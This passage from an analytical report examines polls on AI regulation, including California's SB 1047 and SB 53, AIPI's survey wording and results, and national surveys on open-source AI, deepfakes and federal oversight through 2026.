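The polls are little help in judging whether voters would have agreed with Newsom, because pollsters had mostly tested other objections, such as lost jobs, damage to open-source AI and burdens on small developers. The closest they tested was the argument in the AIPI and Ball poll that legislation should focus on current harms. CalChamber had also given Newsom different reasons for a veto. In its *Request for Veto* (2024), it objected to "unrealistic guarantees", heavy liability and shutdown requirements.

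AIPI had suggested in August that voters would blame Newsom if he vetoed the bill and a catastrophe followed. In its September release, AIPI acknowledged one reason a governor might accept that risk, describing AI as "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics". No AIPI poll on SB 1047 from after the veto has been found.

### How both sides used the polls afterwards

Supporters of the bill quoted their highest poll numbers. On the day of the veto, Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) described the bill as "supported by 80% of voters nationally". That was the share who chose "sign it" when the question offered no "unsure" option. In Fortune, Brice's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024) was more accurate with "nearly 80%", since 78% had said they supported the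 bill.

*CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, reports that 77% of Californians supported SB 1047. The figure matches Binder's poll, which was four months old, predated the August amendments and gave respondents no opposing arguments. The group could have used the 62% from AIPI and Ball's poll, which was newer and easier to defend.

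Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, cited "overwhelming, bipartisan support" in repeated polls and said tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill. AIPI's July poll found support only 5 points higher among tech workers, a subgroup of unknown size.

Garrison Lovely, the journalist who had obtained the Chamber's question for The American Prospect, made the fullest use of the polls in an October opinion piece for The Guardian. He wrote that six statewide polls with arguments on both sides had found strong majorities for the bill, and that support had risen over time. AIPI's four polls presented both sides and found strong majorities, but Binder's main question gave no opposing argument. Support rose across AIPI's first three polls, then fell to 62% in the fourth, which it wrote with Ball.

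The charge of bias that Lovely attributed to opponents was fair for the Binder and YouGov questions, but it is weaker against the AIPI and Ball poll and doesn't apply to the USC poll. After the veto, opponents mostly argued about innovation rather than public opinion. CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". Pelosi thanked him for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

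Advocates still use polls this way. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (June 2026) cited surveys in two congressional districts to oppose a federal bill that would block state laws on AI development.

### SB 53 and the 2025 Carnegie survey

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on rules for advanced AI. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener drew on the group's recommendations in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in late September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Wiener's office said the bill turned AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. The bill also protected whistleblowers and provided for a public computing cluster. The AI Safety Newsletter called it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

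The industry's response was much milder this time. Wiener had written to Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies in July 2025 to ask for their views. Most executives stayed neutral and Anthropic endorsed the bill, according to Project Liberty (2025), a technology policy organisation. Ball gave SB 53 about a 75% chance of becoming law by the end of September, as quoted in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. On the Lawfare podcast a year earlier, he had suggested separating SB 1047's transparency and whistleblower provisions from the rest. Since most polls had also shown a majority for SB 1047, public support alone can't explain why Newsom signed one bill and vetoed the other. SB 53's weaker text and the lack of an industry campaign against it are more likely reasons.

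The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), from an organisation that takes no institutional position on policy, provides a check on the earlier polls. It surveyed 1,601 adults through YouGov from 27 June to 24 July 2025, in English and Spanish. Of these, 77% wanted the government to require AI companies to run safety tests on their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. Fifty-three per cent strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, and 3% strongly disagreed.

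The 77% happens to match Binder's figure for SB 1047, and it has a similar limitation. Respondents judged a general principle without hearing its possible drawbacks, so the result is better evidence of support for the idea behind the bill than for any particular text.

Klaus and colleagues also asked which AI risks worried Californians most. Privacy came first, at 72%, while 38% chose the use of AI to build or acquire chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Supporters of SB 1047 had made biological weapons central to their case. Klaus and colleagues note that the lower ranking could reflect a considered judgement or less awareness of the risk.

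## National polls on open-source AI, elections and federal regulation

AIPI published at least seven national polls between January and July 2024. In all of them, a majority of respondents preferred caution to speed, but the size of that majority depended heavily on the choices AIPI offered. Most of the national questions were about broad approaches, such as going faster or slower, whereas the California polls were about a particular bill.

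### Open-source AI

AIPI asked about open-source AI in its second poll, which YouGov conducted online with 1,118 voters from 2 to 6 September 2023. In AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it, leaving about 30% who took neither side. AIPI did not quote the question in the release, but explained that it had simplified the wording, with some loss of precision, because it assumed few respondents would have heard of model "weights", the technical term for trained parameters.

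The full wording is available for a later AIPI survey of 1,053 people. The toplines, *AIPI Survey*, give the date as 3 May without a year, but it was almost certainly 2024, because AIPI did not exist in May 2023. AIPI told respondents that an open-source model has public code, which anyone is free to use or change. They then read supporters' argument that open release "democratizes AI" and stops a few companies from holding all its power, and opponents' argument that bad actors could use the models to build biological weapons or spread propaganda. After that, 56% opposed open-sourcing powerful models, 15% were in favour and 29% didn't know. Republicans opposed it by 74% to 5%, and Democrats by 48% to 25%.

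AIPI gave both sides, but it set an abstract benefit against a concrete catastrophe. It left out the arguments that open models encourage innovation and that outside researchers can inspect them for flaws. The order of the questions also mattered, because respondents saw the weapons argument twice in a row. In the previous question, about exports to China, AIPI had mentioned that terrorists could use powerful US models in cyber and biological attacks. The Republicans in this sample may also have been unusual. Among them, 76% thought it would be good to stop AI progress or slow it significantly, compared with 43% of Democrats, a much wider gap than AIPI usually finds.

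In late June 2024, AIPI surveyed 1,040 Americans, with a margin of error of 3.4 points, and gave the results to TIME. The survey found that 63% would make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Support was 73% among Republicans and 59% among Democrats. TIME did not print the question, but it was probably the same one AIPI had asked in May, which gave arguments for and against making such exports illegal. In May, 64% supported a ban and 13% opposed it. *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports that AIPI used the May wording again in January 2025, when 63% were in favor and 15% against.

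TIME suggested that the June poll showed broad scepticism about open-source AI. A strict export ban would stop US companies from openly releasing the models it covered, because people in any country can download an open-weight model. But in the May and January wording, AIPI mentioned this only as the opponents' worry that controls would be hard to enforce "without threatening open source AI models". Many of the 63% may have been picturing a sale to the Chinese government. They could support banning that and still want American universities and small firms to have free models, but they had no way to say so in their answer.

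AIPI tied open models to China again in July, in an online poll of nearly 1,000 people covered in a Politico newsletter, *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024). AIPI asked respondents to choose between more secure models that would protect against Chinese competition and less secure models that might protect free speech, a priority of JD Vance, then Donald Trump's running mate. Respondents favored keeping advanced AI from China by 43 points. To answer, they had to accept that the models that protect free speech are less secure, which many supporters of open models dispute.

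In the same poll, 31% of Trump voters agreed with Vance that open source was a remedy for political bias in AI. Robertson called this lacklustre and did not give the share who disagreed. The 31% is still about six times the 5% of Republicans who had favoured open-sourcing powerful models in May. The questions and groups differ, so the comparison is rough, but open models seem to have appealed more to the right when the subject was political bias rather than biological weapons.

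Mentioning China doesn't always make people more cautious. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose to 33% after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. AIPI mostly presented China as a country that might obtain American models, and much less often as a competitor that might build better ones.

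### Elections and deepfakes

AIPI surveyed 1,021 voters on 15 January 2024, with a margin of error of 5.1 points. AIPI reported that 76% preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large, and 24% preferred one who favours a hands-off policy because the potential economic benefits are so significant. The shares add up to 100%, so AIPI either gave respondents no "not sure" option or left those answers out.

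The two hypothetical candidates differed only on AI, with no party and no position on prices, immigration or abortion. The result therefore shows which AI policy people preferred, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone would change their vote over it. In the same poll, 36% were not sure whether they trusted Joe Biden or Trump more on AI, while 32% chose Biden and 29% chose Trump. If people had already been choosing candidates based on AI policy, fewer would have been unsure about the two likely nominees.

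AIPI published little about deepfakes in 2024. Its main questions on them were in a survey of 1,114 people on 25 and 26 March, reported in *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI*. AIPI described a recording of a famous person doing something wrong, which the person denies is real, and asked respondents whether they would be more likely to think it was real or made by AI.

| Recording | Probably AI | Probably real |
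|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden accepting a bribe | 65% | 35% |
| Donald Trump accepting a bribe | 58% | 42% |
| A little-known moderate politician accepting a bribe | 62% | 38% |
| Taylor Swift insulting her fans | 76% | 24% |

AIPI presented this as a test of whether people believe deepfakes "even when told they aren't real". But respondents knew only that the accused person had denied it, which a guilty politician would also do. The answers are at least as worrying for the opposite reason, because if most voters assume that a damaging recording is fake, a politician caught on a genuine one can easily escape blame by denying it.

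In a survey of 1,481 voters from 1 to 5 June, AIPI found that 64% would require broadcasters to disclose when a political advertisement was made with AI, including 73% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Seventy percent of voters supported rules to prevent AI misinformation, and 7% opposed them. AIPI's published results from 2024 do not cover whether voters expected AI to affect the presidential election.

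Elon University asked that question in a survey of 1,020 adults that Ipsos conducted from 19 to 21 April. Ipsos used a panel that people can join only if it randomly selects them. The margin of error was 3.2 points. AIPI's January sample was almost the same size, but its margin of 5.1 points implies the precision of about 370 randomly chosen people, compared with about 940 for Elon's.

Rainie and Husser (2024), in *AI & Politics '24*, reported that 78% of adults thought at least one of three abuses of AI was "very" or "somewhat" likely to affect the election outcome: manipulating social media (73%), generating fake information, video or audio (70%), and targeting some voters to persuade them not to vote (62%). No more than 37% thought any one of these was very likely to do so, according to the full results in Elon University's *AI and elections, politics and democracy* (2024).

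Before its questionnaire listed any abuses, Elon University asked whether AI would help or hurt the election process. Only 39% expected it to hurt, 5% expected it to help, 17% expected little effect and 37% were not sure. Both results show more worry than hope, but the 78% depends on respondents having been shown specific abuses.

In Elon's survey, this worry did little to help either candidate. Asked who would do a better job of dealing with the development of AI, 24% chose Biden, 22% chose Trump, 29% said neither and 23% were not sure. On the economy, only 26% said neither or were not sure. Partisans who chose a candidate on AI nearly always picked their own party's candidate. Among Democrats, for example, 55% chose Biden and 4% chose Trump.

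Voters agreed more on rules for deepfakes than on who should write those rules. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Maryland survey from early 2024, gave registered voters short briefings and arguments for and against each proposal. Very large majorities in both parties backed federal regulation of deepfakes and of AI that makes potentially harmful decisions. AIPI's two-sided questions used a similar method and produced similar results, which makes it less likely that AIPI's results came only from its choice of arguments.

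### Federal regulation

AIPI's March survey also covered "dual-use" AI, systems with both helpful and harmful uses. For each example, respondents could choose never to develop the technology, to develop it slowly under regulation, or to let private companies develop it freely.

| Benefit and harm described | Never develop | Slow and regulated | Develop freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research; biological weapons | 33% | 60% | 7% |
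| Defence against cyberattacks; launching them | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| Elegant writing; scam emails | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| Riveting films; fake videos smearing public figures | 53% | 40% | 7% |
| Beautiful art; child pornography | 63% | 32% | 5% |

Taken literally, these answers mean that more people would ban an AI that might write scam emails than one that might design biological weapons. Respondents probably gave a lot of weight to the benefits, and valued longer lives more than better writing. AI that could write also already existed. Elon's survey a month later found that 23% of adults had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, so "never develop" was no longer a realistic option. The answers show distaste for certain uses of AI more than support for a policy.

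In its 18 May survey of 1,089 registered voters, AIPI showed respondents videos of OpenAI's new GPT-4o model and told them that OpenAI had disbanded its long-term safety team, whose departing leader had complained of a lack of resources. Afterwards, 77% said they wanted the government to mandate safety testing of powerful models instead of leaving it to companies, including 82% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. In January, without that introduction, 65% had preferred government regulation to self-regulation by companies. The questions differ, so the introduction may not explain the whole gap, but respondents who have just heard that a company neglected safety are unlikely to trust companies to test themselves.

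In AIPI's survey of 3 May, 50% agreed that it would be good to stop or significantly slow AI progress, 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure. Later in the same questionnaire, AIPI asked whether AI progress should go faster or slower, and 83% said slower while 17% said faster. The earlier question's stronger wording accounts for some of the difference. The later question also made people who were happy with the current pace choose faster or slower, which can increase the share who say slower.

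AIPI's late June poll had a similar problem. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible". The careful option included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, while the fast option included the prospect of being the first country to have extremely powerful AI. A December 2025 Fox News poll, which drew its sample from a national voter file, had a broadly similar result, with about eight in ten voters preferring a careful approach and two in ten preferring speed to stay ahead of China.

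In its July poll, AIPI asked what Trump should do in a second term and offered a wider range of answers. Of the respondents, 29% chose the strictest possible regulation, 38% chose removing barriers but adding rules to ensure that AI is safe, and only 4% chose removing all regulations. Another 29% were not sure. Biden and Trump voters chose the strictest option at almost the same rate, 30% and 31%.

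This question is more useful than most of AIPI's forced choices because it separates people who want strict rules from people who want some rules. The largest group chose an answer that includes both deregulation and safety, so supporters of either policy could cite the result. Robertson also reported that 43% of Republicans favoured repealing Biden's executive order on AI, 20 points more than Democrats. AIPI's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations* found that 64% of Republicans supported the order when Biden issued it in 2023. Republican support may have fallen once repeal was Trump's policy, although the two questions are not the same.

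### Why 80% and 24% add up to more than 100

AIPI's most quoted federal figure comes from the survey of 1 to 5 June. The release has an April date in its web address, but it mentions the Senate's AI roadmap, published in May. AIPI reported that 80% of voters preferred mandatory safety measures, with a government board certifying new models before release, and that "only 24%" preferred to let companies regulate themselves. These figures add up to 104%, so they can't come from a question where each person picked one approach.

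AIPI did not explain the total, but it said it had presented four approaches and forced people to choose between them. Respondents most likely saw the approaches two at a time, as in AIPI's 2023 MaxDiff question in California. Four options make six pairs, and each option appears in three of them. If each percentage is the share of match-ups that an option won, the four percentages add up to 200. Figures of 80 and 24 would leave 96 for the other two approaches, or an average of 48 each.

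AIPI's January 2025 survey supports this reading. It asked people to choose between three of these approaches in pairs and published every result. Among respondents who made a choice, 74% preferred safety mandates to a ban on larger AI systems and 91% preferred them to no regulation, an average of 83%. No regulation averaged 18% in its two pairings. These averages are close to 80 and 24.

If this is right, "80% of voters" is a mistake. The figure would instead mean that respondents usually chose safety mandates over the alternatives AIPI offered, which is still a strong result. NYU Stern's *Trump Should Keep His New AI and Crypto Czar, David Sacks, Accountable* (December 2024) quoted AIPI's figure as the share of voters who wanted such rules. The best replacement is the 73% who chose safety mandates over no regulation in January 2025, when 7% chose no regulation and 20% were not sure.

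### After the 2024 election

AIPI seems to have published only one poll between the November election and the end of the year, and it is undated on AIPI's *Media* page. In that poll, 62% of voters preferred Elon Musk's approach of building AI infrastructure while managing catastrophic risks, and 11% preferred the investor Marc Andreessen's hands-off approach. AIPI called Musk's approach "balanced" in its headline. Without the question or the sample, it's impossible to tell how much of the lead came from the policies and how much from the two names or AIPI's descriptions.

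AIPI's survey of 1,228 people from 19 to 21 January 2025 is much better documented. It found that 56% supported a permanent basis in law for the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that set voluntary standards, while 12% were opposed and 32% were not sure. Support fell to 47% for a bill that would also have created testing facilities and research prizes, and 38% were not sure. As in California, people were more willing to support safety in general than a particular bill.

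### National opinion in 2026

AIPI repeated its paired questions, with somewhat different wording, in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.2 points.

| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety mandates or no regulation | 73% to 7% (20% unsure) | 78% to 8% (14% unsure) |
| Safety mandates or a ban on more powerful AI | 58% to 20% (22% unsure) | 66% to 21% (13% unsure) |
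| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 48% to 18% (34% unsure) | 63% to 17% (20% unsure) |

The losing option had almost the same share in both years, and the winning option gained as fewer people were unsure. Undecided people could have moved towards regulation. The change could also reflect the different sample, because likely voters tend to have firmer political views than the general public.

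AIPI also tested how wording affected support for federal oversight. Across eight questions, support ranged from 59% for national-security tests of the most capable models to 78% when the choice was between mandatory standards and no regulation. AIPI took this as evidence that a majority supports oversight however the question is framed, but quoting the 78% alone would hide how much support varied with the wording.

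An independent survey found a majority near the middle of AIPI's range. The research company SSRS surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March 2026 for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). It found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. The answer options did not mention weapons or catastrophes, and they included one for people content with current policy.

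The surveys differ more on the gap between the parties. AIPI called partisan differences "negligible", with 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans choosing standards over no regulation. Annenberg found that 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Some Republicans may have been reluctant to criticise a government led by Trump, which AIPI's question did not require them to judge. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, a gap of 13 points, compared with AIPI's 5 and Annenberg's 24. Overall, 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025.

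AI still looked like a weak reason to choose a candidate. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump, 24% answered "about the same" on AI regulation, the largest share for any of the issues. Yet 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have handled AI regulation better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but most people still judged the two politicians on AI largely as they judged them on the other issues.

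AIPI reported a similar result in a later poll, in which three in four likely voters supported the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026. In June, voters had preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Support for the accord was 88% among Republicans and 60% among Democrats, although in June Democrats had been slightly more likely than Republicans to support mandatory standards.
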